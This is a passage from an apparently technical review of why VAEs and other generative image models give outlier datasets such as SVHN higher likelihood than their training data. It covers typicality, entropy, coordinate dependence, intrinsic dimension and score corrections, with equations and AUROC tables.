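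The grey model had three latent layers and Bernoulli noise. The first colour model had four layers, and the second, a more powerful design called BIVA, had ten. The noise in both colour models was a mixture of logistic distributions divided into brightness levels.

| Training set → outliers | Model and score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | Three layers, ELBO | 0.268 |
| | Three layers, $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ | 0.964 |
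| | Three layers, $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ with 250 importance samples | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Four layers, $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ | 0.811 |
| | BIVA, $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ | 0.891 |

The ELBO of 0.268 shows that extra layers alone do not prevent the inversion. The researchers trained on random black-and-white versions of the clothing images, which makes the Bernoulli distribution valid but does not remove its bias against grey.

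The choice of $k$ weakens Havtorn and colleagues' claim that their score makes no assumptions about outliers. For each outlier dataset, they report the $k$ with the highest AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the four-layer model's averages, in bits per dimension, show that this choice matters.

| Test images | Ordinary likelihood | Increase at $k=1$ | Increase at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
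| SVHN | 2.62 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

At $k=1$, the photographs lose more on average than the house numbers, which is the wrong order for detecting outliers. At $k=2$, the house numbers lose more. In practice, the researchers suggest computing the score for every $k$ and flagging an image if any value differs greatly from those of familiar images. The AUROCs above do not come from this procedure. The researchers also acknowledge that the score would probably fail on outliers that differ from the training data only in low-level detail.

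### Dividing the code among the layers

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, examined how the size of each layer affects this score. They fixed the total number of latent coordinates $b$ and made each layer smaller than the one below by the same ratio $r$. With $N$ layers, layer $i$ then has

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

coordinates, rounded to whole numbers. For three layers, 32 coordinates and a ratio of 0.5, this gives 18, 9 and 5. If the higher layers are too small, they can't hold enough information about the image. If they are too large, they may store details that don't help to distinguish familiar images from outliers.

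Under assumptions about how layer size affects detection, Williamson and colleagues proved that a best ratio exists. The proof doesn't give its value, so they trained models with ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Training set | Best ratio | Coordinates from lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.75 | 14, 10, 8 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 18, 9, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 170, 43, 11 |

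These layouts detected outliers better than those that Williamson's group took from Havtorn's work, such as 8, 16 and 8 for grey images, and better than layouts with nearly equal layers or a narrow middle layer. For each training set, one ratio was best against nearly all the outlier datasets, although the ratio mattered little when the outliers were easy to recognise.

More information in the top layer did not always improve outlier detection. In the CIFAR-10 models, the estimated information that the top code carried about the image rose sharply with the ratio, but detection was best at a ratio of 0.25. Williamson and colleagues found each best ratio by measuring detection on the outliers themselves, so someone training on a new dataset would need example outliers to repeat the search.

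## Would a perfect density model rank the images correctly?

Negative samples, different priors and extra latent layers all reduce the inversion in some cases, but that doesn't show whether the inversion is a mistake. A VAE might give house numbers high likelihood because it has learned the distribution of photographs badly. Or the true distribution might have a higher density at house numbers, and then a better model would rank the images the same way. Researchers disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about the true distribution.

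### Typicality

A perfect model can assign higher density to an outlier than to typical samples. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates, one for each pixel value in a colour image. The density is highest at the origin, and the log-density at any other point $x$ is lower by $\|x\|^2/2$. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so a typical sample's log-density is about 1,536 nats below the origin's, with a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

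Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin, because the much greater volume at that distance outweighs the lower density. If the outliers were points near the origin, an exactly correct model would rank them above practically every inlier.

The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set. It consists of the points whose log-density is close to the distribution's average. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested whether this idea helps detect unfamiliar images. Their two-sided test flags an image if its likelihood is unusually far above or below the median for familiar images. The table compares this test's AUROCs with those of the ordinary one-sided test, for VAEs with 64 latent coordinates.

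| Training set → outliers | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet → SVHN | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The two-sided test detects unfamiliar images much better than likelihood does where likelihood was badly inverted, but slightly worse where low likelihood was already a useful signal. With 512 latent coordinates, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.04 using likelihood and 0.85 using the two-sided test. Wang and colleagues also fitted a single multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10's pixels. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, so the inversion does not require a deep network.

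These results fit the typicality argument but don't prove it. If a faulty model gave house numbers far too high a likelihood, their scores would also be unusual, and a two-sided test would detect them just as well. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make this point in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

They also question why the typical set should define what is familiar. For a long sequence of coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% heads. It excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most probable single sequence. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability can't be the reason for preferring the typical set.

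### Entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the inliers, $Q$ that of the outliers, and $P_\theta$ the model. Writing $\log p_\theta(x)$ as $\log p(x) - \log\frac{p(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$ and averaging over the inliers gives

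$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$, which is larger for more varied data. The same step for the outliers gives $-H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$. The outliers therefore score higher on average when

$$H(P) - H(Q) > \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

Inversion occurs if the outliers' entropy is lower than the training distribution's by more than the outliers' extra divergence from the model. For a perfect model, the training distribution's divergence from the model is zero. Kim and colleagues' theorem on the number of dimensions uses the same condition.

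The two-number linear example from earlier illustrates the trade-off. The inliers have variances of 4 and 1, and the model fits them perfectly.

| Outlier variances | Entropy lower by (nats) | Divergence from the model (nats) | Outliers' average lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.49 | 1.05 | −0.56 |

Both sets of outliers have lower entropy than the inliers, but only one produces an inversion. Low entropy alone is therefore not enough.

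Outliers can lead on average even if most of them don't score higher, because a few extreme images can raise the average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that an outlier scores higher. If the average lead is $\mu$ and the difference between two images' scores has variance $\sigma^2$, this probability is at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. With 1,000 independent copies of the first example, the lead is 500 nats and the standard deviation 35, so the probability is at least 99.5%. For a single copy, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

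Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two parts on images because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The Glow scores of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A dataset's score under a model trained on it equals the dataset's entropy plus the model's error. If Glow fits each dataset about equally well, the difference between two such scores approximates the difference in entropy.

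| Training set → outliers | Entropy advantage of outliers (bits per dimension) | Extra divergence (bits per dimension) | Outliers' lead (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 1.70 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 1.41 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

By this estimate, the Glow model trained on clothes penalises digits for being unfamiliar, but the penalty is only a third of their advantage in entropy. For house numbers, the penalty is an even smaller share of that advantage.

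### Entropy in VAEs

The argument carries over to the ELBO with one more term. Let $G_Q$ be the average gap between $\log p_\theta(x)$ and the ELBO for the outliers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{ELBO}(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - G_Q$$

*A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) points out that a VAE's ELBO can therefore be higher on test data than on training data if the test data have lower entropy. In one Fashion-MNIST experiment, all the pictures were of clothes, and some VAEs trained on randomly altered pictures gave higher ELBOs to unaltered test pictures, which vary less, than to the altered ones.

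However, entropy cannot explain why the noise model matters, because the entropies of clothes and digits depend on the datasets and the units of the pixel values, not on the decoder. A categorical VAE trained on clothes ranks digits above clothes, while a Gaussian one ranks them below. If both models score the same pixel data, the difference must come from the divergences or from the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood. The digits' entropy advantage is about 920 nats per image by the Glow estimate, so the Gaussian VAE's penalty for unfamiliar strokes must exceed that.

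The decomposition also requires a proper probability distribution, which the Bernoulli formula doesn't define over grey values. The "divergence" of a Bernoulli VAE from grey images can therefore be negative, and comparing entropies no longer gives a reliable prediction.

### Raising the outliers' entropy

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the entropy account by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then adding Gaussian noise to outliers from SVHN. The AUROC rose steadily as they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.02, and approached 1 above about 0.01.

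They also proved that the inliers' average lead over the noisy outliers is at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The first term is a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy outliers, and it grows with $\sigma$.

The experiment is consistent with the entropy account but can't isolate the effect of entropy. Like the fainter noise that Lu and colleagues used, this noise also pushes the images in directions where photographs hardly vary, which raises their divergence from the model. The AUROC reflects both entropy and divergence, but the bound leaves out divergence.

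In practice, a user can't add noise only to the outliers. Kim and Yoon therefore compare each test image with the training images, using features from a network trained on a large image collection. The less an image resembles its closest match, the more noise they add before computing its likelihood with the flow. With this method, familiar images had higher likelihoods than outliers on ten pairs of datasets.

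The method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow only measures how strong the noise is, and only the other network recognises unfamiliar images. They conclude that the flow's ranking depends mainly on entropy, not on the content of the image. They did not test VAEs.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is the wrong quantity even if a model estimates it perfectly. An image can be stored in many ways without losing information, such as with a different brightness scale. Whether it is an outlier shouldn't depend on this choice. But if an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $y = f(x)$, the density becomes

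$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so it falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ pushes them together.

Suppose the new scale stores the square root of each pixel's brightness. The density at a pixel with brightness $x$ is multiplied by $2\sqrt{x}$, which is 0.2 at a brightness of 0.01 and 1 at a brightness of 0.25. If all 784 pixels of an image are at 0.01, the change lowers its log-density by 1,262 nats. An image of the same size with all pixels at 0.25 keeps the same log-density. If the darker image was 500 nats ahead before the change, it would now be 762 nats behind.

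Le Lan and Dinh proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. For nearly any score assigned to the points, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes each point's density equal its score, and the change needs to alter only one coordinate. Another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. The typicality test has the same weakness, because new coordinates can make the distribution uniform, so that every point has the same density and none is atypical.

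They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, about one in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are various dark shades. A person would call the white pixels anomalous. The dark pixels are about a thousand times as numerous, but they are spread over a volume of colours a thousand times larger, so both groups have the same density. A density test would instead flag pixels of one particular dark grey, which nobody would notice.

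### Which noise models depend on coordinates?

The argument applies directly to VAEs with Gaussian or continuous Bernoulli noise, because both give densities. It also qualifies the claim that Gaussian noise is neutral between pixel values, which holds only on the brightness scale the experimenter uses. A VAE with fixed-width Gaussian noise on the square root of brightness gives every perfectly reconstructed pixel the same score on that scale. On the original scale, the same noise model gives darker ones higher scores, and a pixel with brightness 0.01 scores 1.61 nats more than one with brightness 0.25.

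Quantized Gaussian and categorical noise models assign probabilities to brightness levels. Renaming the levels doesn't change any image's probability, so it doesn't change a perfect model's ranking. But as Le Lan and Dinh note, probabilities depend on how one divides the data into discrete values. If a categorical decoder spreads its probability evenly over four neighbouring levels, the true level has a log-probability of −1.39 nats. Merging those four levels into one would raise this to 0, while a pixel the decoder already predicted with certainty would gain nothing. A coarser scale could therefore raise the likelihood of textured images relative to flat ones.

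Bernoulli noise also gives probabilities on black-and-white data. On grey images, its scores are neither probabilities nor proper densities, so the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply. The scores still depend on the brightness scale, however.

The categorical VAEs of Xiao and colleagues and the quantized Gaussian VAE of Csiszárik and colleagues show strong inversions too, so the problem can occur without densities. Le Lan and Dinh's theorems show that a density ranking has no guaranteed meaning, but they don't imply that house numbers in particular will outrank photographs.

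### Likelihood answers a different question

Li and colleagues make a related objection to most detection methods, many of which rely on a classifier trained on familiar classes. Some measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither measurement directly tests whether the image comes from a different distribution. A network that tells cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the aeroplane shares the features that separate them. A classifier may also be uncertain about a picture that contains several familiar objects, even though the picture is not an outlier.

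In one test, Li's group trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier represented dogs much like cats, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A larger network or more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A density model seems better suited because it measures how common an image is among the familiar ones. But to decide whether the image is an outlier, one also needs to know how common it is among outliers. By Bayes' rule, the relevant quantity is the ratio

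$$\frac{p(x\,|\,\text{outlier})}{p(x)}$$

which, unlike $p(x)$ alone, doesn't change with the coordinates.

They illustrate the difference with inliers from a normal distribution centred at 0 and outliers from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The perfect model of the inliers gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred at −10 fits the inliers badly, but its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible, because it ranks every point by how far left it lies. This ranking works only because the outliers lie mostly to the right of the inliers. If the outliers were centred at −2, the same model would score 0.08.

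Li's group found the same conflict when they fitted normal distributions to a classifier's features for ImageNet. Detection steadily improved as they replaced the estimated covariances with increasingly simple ones, even though this made the fit worse. Their results for flows and for the Diffusion Transformer also showed that a good generative model was not necessarily a good detector.

### The case for blaming the model

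Zhang and colleagues proved that for any score, there are outliers it can't distinguish from familiar data, even with a perfect model. For example, suppose we move each sample from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the origin the same. Unlike the originals, the moved points all lie on the line, but their densities under the original distribution are unchanged, so likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.5.

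They don't think this explains the failure on images. They argue that none of the pictures drawn from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would be a house number, however many one drew. House numbers should therefore have zero probability, and a perfect model would detect every one. If real models give them high likelihood, those models have learned the distribution incorrectly.

Such an error can be very small. Suppose the familiar distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of its probability from them to 10,000 possible outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image has 0.00000099, so every outlier outranks every familiar image, although the model generates an outlier only once in a hundred draws. The average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the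 probability is enough to produce the same ranking, and the average falls by 0.0001 nats.

A small amount of misplaced probability would be hard to notice from the model's samples or its test likelihood. The example also fits the direction of the inversion. There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, so the same misplaced probability gives each smooth image a larger share than it would give each textured one.

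Zhang's group also trained PixelCNN++ to give known outliers low likelihood, and the likelihood of familiar images remained high. This suggests that the network can represent a better solution but that ordinary training doesn't find it. Similarly, auxiliary negative samples enabled a Gaussian VAE trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers as outliers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that flows miss outliers because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general ways of transforming images, which aren't specific to the training set.

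### Model error in VAEs

Other work traces the error to particular parts of the model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single bell curve to data that rarely fall near their average. The best fit peaks at that average, so its most likely point is highly unusual in the real data. A standard normal prior might cause a similar problem in a VAE. *Resultant* (2024) argues that this prior may not match the encoder's codes for a complex dataset, so the KL term penalises familiar images too heavily.

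*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead attributes the problem to relying on a single trained network. Many different networks could have produced the training data, and they may assign different likelihoods to unfamiliar images. But in Glazunov and Zarras's experiments, averaging the likelihood over 200 decoders did not remove the inversion between clothes and digits. If model error causes the inversion, all these decoders must make much the same error.

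### Do the distributions overlap?

Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on their claim that house numbers have zero probability under the true distribution. They admit that this claim cannot be tested. Le Lan and Dinh doubt it, and point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere, so the two distributions overlap.

This overlap is not enough to produce an inversion, which requires the true distribution to have substantial density at house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 0.1 at every pixel value. The log-density at the house number is then about 153,600 nats below the peak around that photograph, while a typical noisy version of the photograph is about 1,536 nats below it. A perfect model would therefore still rank the house number far lower.

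Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem similarly concede that if the distributions don't overlap and the model is perfect, the outliers' divergence from the model is infinite, and lower entropy can't make up for it. Real models give house numbers finite log-likelihoods, so they conclude that model error may be part of the explanation. A VAE with Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so it can't match a distribution that excludes house numbers.

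Zhang's group also argues that overlap would mean a worse model could be a better detector, which they consider implausible. To demonstrate this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Li and colleagues later found the same thing in models of real data, which makes this consequence seem less strange.

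### High density in a thin region

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that photographs and house numbers probably don't overlap. To explain how a model can give house numbers such high density yet never generate them, they use intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can change while still looking like the rest of its dataset.

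They describe a model in three dimensions that mixes two normal distributions. The familiar one has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third, like a thin sheet. The other, which stands for the outliers, is wide in only one direction, like a thread, and holds a tiny share $\delta$ of the probability. The ratio of their peak densities is

$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

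If $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Each further direction in which the outliers are thin multiplies the density ratio by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. With ten such directions and $\sigma/\varepsilon = 10$, the outliers could be ten times as dense even if they had only a billionth of the probability.

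This also explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction. If outliers with more intrinsic dimensions than the familiar data had high density, their large volume would give them a high total probability, and the model would often generate them.

To test the explanation, Kamkari and colleagues used only the trained model to estimate the intrinsic dimension around each image. For a flow, they counted the directions in which small changes to the code noticeably change the image. They flagged an image if its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension was low. The table gives AUROCs.

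| Training set → outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both measures | Diffusion model, likelihood | Diffusion model, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |

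Adding intrinsic dimension fixes both well-known failures without making detection worse in the reverse directions, as the explanation predicts. The figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, the curve uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most outliers. A user who has never seen the outliers couldn't choose that pair.

Kamkari's group disagrees with Zhang's about whether a poor fit explains the high likelihood of unfamiliar images. Flows trained on clothes gave digits higher likelihoods than they gave clothes they had generated themselves. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so a perfect model can rank unfamiliar images higher. But this shows only that the flow's distribution has a region of high density and little total probability around the digits. The true distribution of clothes may have no such region, in which case the flow is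 still wrong there. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because Kamkari's concerns how the high density arises and Zhang's concerns whether it should be there.

Wang and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with a VAE. They treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and generated outliers by setting half of each latent code to zero. These codes lie closer to the peak of the prior, and the resulting images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. A perfect model of this VAE's distribution would therefore also rank the outliers higher. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of the VAE's samples did so, while an energy-based model, another kind of density model, separated the two groups much less clearly. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on limited data can't be trusted to estimate density far from that data, whichever way they rank the outliers.

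Kamkari's group has not tested intrinsic dimension in VAEs but expects it to work, with the decoder replacing the flow. The noise model would matter too. A Gaussian VAE's density can't be thinner than the noise in any direction, so a wide fixed variance should limit how dense a thin region can become.

### Why inversion is rare in tables

If likelihood itself were at fault, one might expect inversions in every kind of data. Kim and colleagues looked for them in the 47 tabular datasets mentioned earlier, whose rows consist of separate measurements instead of pixels. They argue that a low AUROC alone isn't surprising, because some anomalies are hard for any method to find. They therefore call a result counterintuitive only if it meets two conditions:

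- More than a chosen share $\beta$ of competing methods have a higher AUROC.
- Each of those methods is ahead by more than a chosen margin $\gamma$.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly qualifies under Glow, which has an AUROC of 0.064 while other methods exceed 0.9. A Bernoulli VAE's AUROC of about 0.6 on the same pair could also qualify, even though it is above 0.5 and so the ranking isn't inverted.

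They compared a simple flow with 13 other methods and found no counterintuitive result. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best method had 0.836. The flow fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other methods also fell below 0.5. The second condition is strict, since a single competitor with a tiny lead is enough to rule out a counterintuitive result. The strictness makes little difference here, because no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset.

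Kim and colleagues point to weaker correlations between columns, as well as the smaller number of dimensions. They measure correlation indirectly, by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns or pixel values. If the values are strongly correlated, the data vary in few independent ways and the ratio is low. The ratio is at most 2% for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, compared with 39% to 81% for four tabular datasets they list as examples.

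The link between this ratio and detection is less certain. The flow ranked third or lower on 28 tabular datasets, and 82% of these had a ratio below 0.5. That percentage is little evidence of a link without the corresponding percentage for the 19 datasets on which the flow did better.

The flow also did well on images that another network had first converted into 512 features, outperforming the six deep-learning competitors on nine of ten image and text datasets. For CIFAR-10, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose from 11 in raw pixels to 23 in these features, even though there are far fewer features than pixel values. These results support the view that the representation matters, but the conversion changes both the number of dimensions and the correlations, and adds knowledge from the other network's training.

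The tabular study tested only likelihoods from flows. A VAE would need a suitable noise model for each type of column, such as Bernoulli noise for yes-or-no answers and Gaussian noise for measurements. These noise models give different scores to a perfect reconstruction, so the choice of noise could affect how much each column contributes to the likelihood, even in data where flows rarely fail.

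## Which corrections to the score work, and what do they show about the cause?

Many proposed corrections change only the score, not the trained VAE. Each is based on an explanation of the inversion, so its results also test that explanation. For example, if black pixels were the only cause, removing the extra likelihood they receive should correct the inversion for every pair of datasets, whichever one the VAE was trained on.

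Most corrections subtract a term from the log-likelihood, which amounts to dividing the likelihood by a second quantity. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) justifies such ratios in general with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Of all scores, the ratio of the inlier density to the outlier density detects the most outliers at every false-alarm rate. Users don't know the outlier density in advance, so each correction uses a substitute for it.

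### Subtracting the perfect-reconstruction score

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether the noise model's formula causes the inversion by removing its effect. Their bias-corrected score is

$$\log p_c(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x\,|\,\hat{x} = x)$$

The subtracted term is the image's perfect-reconstruction score, which the user can compute without retraining the VAE.

In this example, the decoder uses Bernoulli noise, and two images each have 784 pixels and a KL term of 16 nats. The first is a piece of clothing, half mid-grey and half black, and the decoder is off by 0.1 at every pixel. The second is a digit in pure black and white. The decoder is off by 0.5 at 100 pixels, where it puts the strokes in the wrong place, and by 0.1 elsewhere.

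| | Clothing (nats) | Digit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-reconstruction score | −271.7 | 0 |
| Cost of errors | −49.3 | −141.4 |
| KL term | −16.0 | −16.0 |
| ELBO | −337.0 | −157.4 |
| Bias-corrected score | −65.3 | −157.4 |

The digit leads by 180 nats before the correction, although the decoder reproduces it much less accurately. Afterwards the clothing leads by 92.

Under Gaussian noise with a fixed width, the correction subtracts the same constant from every image's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The perfect-reconstruction score therefore can't explain why Gaussian VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

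Categorical noise has no bias in its formula, but trained decoders are more certain about pixels near black and white. Chauhan and colleagues estimate this bias from the training images. For each of the 256 brightness levels, they average the probability that the decoder gives to the true level, then subtract the logarithm of that average from the pixel's log-likelihood. If the average is 0.5 for black pixels and 0.02 for mid-grey ones, a mid-grey test pixel with probability 0.02 scores zero after the correction, while a black one with probability 0.1 scores log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The corrected score compares how well the decoder predicted a pixel with how well it usually does at that brightness. They use the same procedure for truncated Gaussian noise.

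### Contrast stretching

The published results combine this correction with a second one, for contrast. Chauhan and colleagues rescale every training and test image so that its pixel values cover the whole brightness range:

$$x_i' = \min\left(\max\left(0,\ \frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95} - P_5}\right),\ 1\right)$$

$P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the image's own pixel values. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, a pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.5 and one at 0.5 becomes 1. The formula is undefined for a uniform image, because both percentiles are equal, but the study's outlier datasets contain no such images.

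Contrast stretching makes the pixel variances of different datasets more alike, so it tests Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation for the inversion. If low variance were the main reason that images of house numbers get high likelihood, stretching should remove most of their advantage.

Chauhan and colleagues trained each VAE six times, with 20 latent coordinates. With continuous Bernoulli noise, the two corrections together gave a perfect AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. For a VAE trained on the celebrity faces in CelebA, they raised the AUROCs against four other photographic datasets from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Results with categorical noise also improved in nearly every case. Computing the score takes only one pass through the network, so it is up to 100 times faster than competing methods.

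The CIFAR-10 VAE was the exception, with corrected AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.66 on every outlier dataset except random noise, according to the paper's *Appendices*. Its AUROC against SVHN is therefore at most 0.66, hardly better than the figure of about 0.6 from plain Bernoulli likelihood. So neither pixel brightness nor contrast can fully explain the result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Chauhan and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the variety of its images. A VAE has to reproduce each feature in its exact place, so it learns most from datasets in which features have regular positions, such as faces centred in the frame. To test this, they trained separate VAEs on aeroplanes, ships, frogs and deer, and the average AUROC rose by 6 to 20 points. They also shifted road signs by up to 10 pixels, turned faces upside down and rotated cars by 90 degrees. In each case, a VAE trained on the unaltered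 images gave the altered ones lower corrected likelihoods. The single-category VAEs still performed worse than those trained on cars or road signs, so variety accounts for only part of the failure.

### The spread of the log-likelihood

Yong and colleagues proposed a different score that also removes the pixel bias. They draw several latent codes or sets of network weights, compute the log-likelihood $\ell_t(x)$ with each, and take the variance:

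$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_t(x) - \bar{\ell}(x)\right)^2$$

One correction treats an image as an outlier if its score varies widely across samples, on the assumption that a model should be less certain about images unlike its training data. The score an image would get for a perfect reconstruction is the same in every sample, so it doesn't affect the variance. Yong and colleagues found no relationship between the variance and the proportion of black pixels. For VAEs, they drew 100 codes per image and obtained the following AUROCs.

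| Noise model | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 0.982 | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.948 |
| Continuous Bernoulli | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.077 | 0.947 |
| Gaussian | 0.948 | 0.982 | 0.048 | 0.964 |

Using the variance makes the Bernoulli VAE behave almost exactly like a Gaussian one. The Gaussian VAE's ordinary reconstruction score had AUROCs of 0.987 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.045 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Removing the pixel bias fixes the first pair, but on the second, SVHN images almost always score higher than CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that the Bernoulli formula had been offsetting the inversion on colour images. CIFAR-10's pixel values vary more than SVHN's, so more of them probably lie near black or white, where the formula gives higher scores.

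The variance probably fails on house numbers because it depends on the size of the reconstruction error. Suppose the decoder is off by 0.1 at a pixel, and a new code moves its output 0.01 further from the correct value. The squared error then rises by 0.0021. If the decoder is off by only 0.05, the same movement adds 0.0011. Images that the decoder reproduces well therefore tend to have a small variance, whether they are familiar or not.

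### WAIC and Bayesian VAEs

The ensemble score that Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed in 2018 is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood from its average:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p(x|\theta)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p(x|\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for one model's weights. The score tests the idea that the inversion comes from relying on a single network.

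In Yong's Bernoulli VAEs, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.454 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.604 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the results for the average log-likelihood alone. A likely reason is that Yong and colleagues divide log-likelihoods by the number of pixels before computing WAIC, which subtracts their variance from their average. Suppose an image's log-likelihoods average −240 nats with a standard deviation of 10. Without the division, WAIC is −240 − 100, or −340. With it, the average becomes −0.306 and the variance 0.00016, so subtracting the variance barely changes the score. Two studies that both report WAIC may therefore be using very different scores.

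Glazunov and Zarras tested WAIC and several measures of spread on their Bayesian VAEs, which have Bernoulli noise and 200 sampled decoders. One measure was the disagreement score from *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It turns the decoders' likelihoods into weights that add up to 1:

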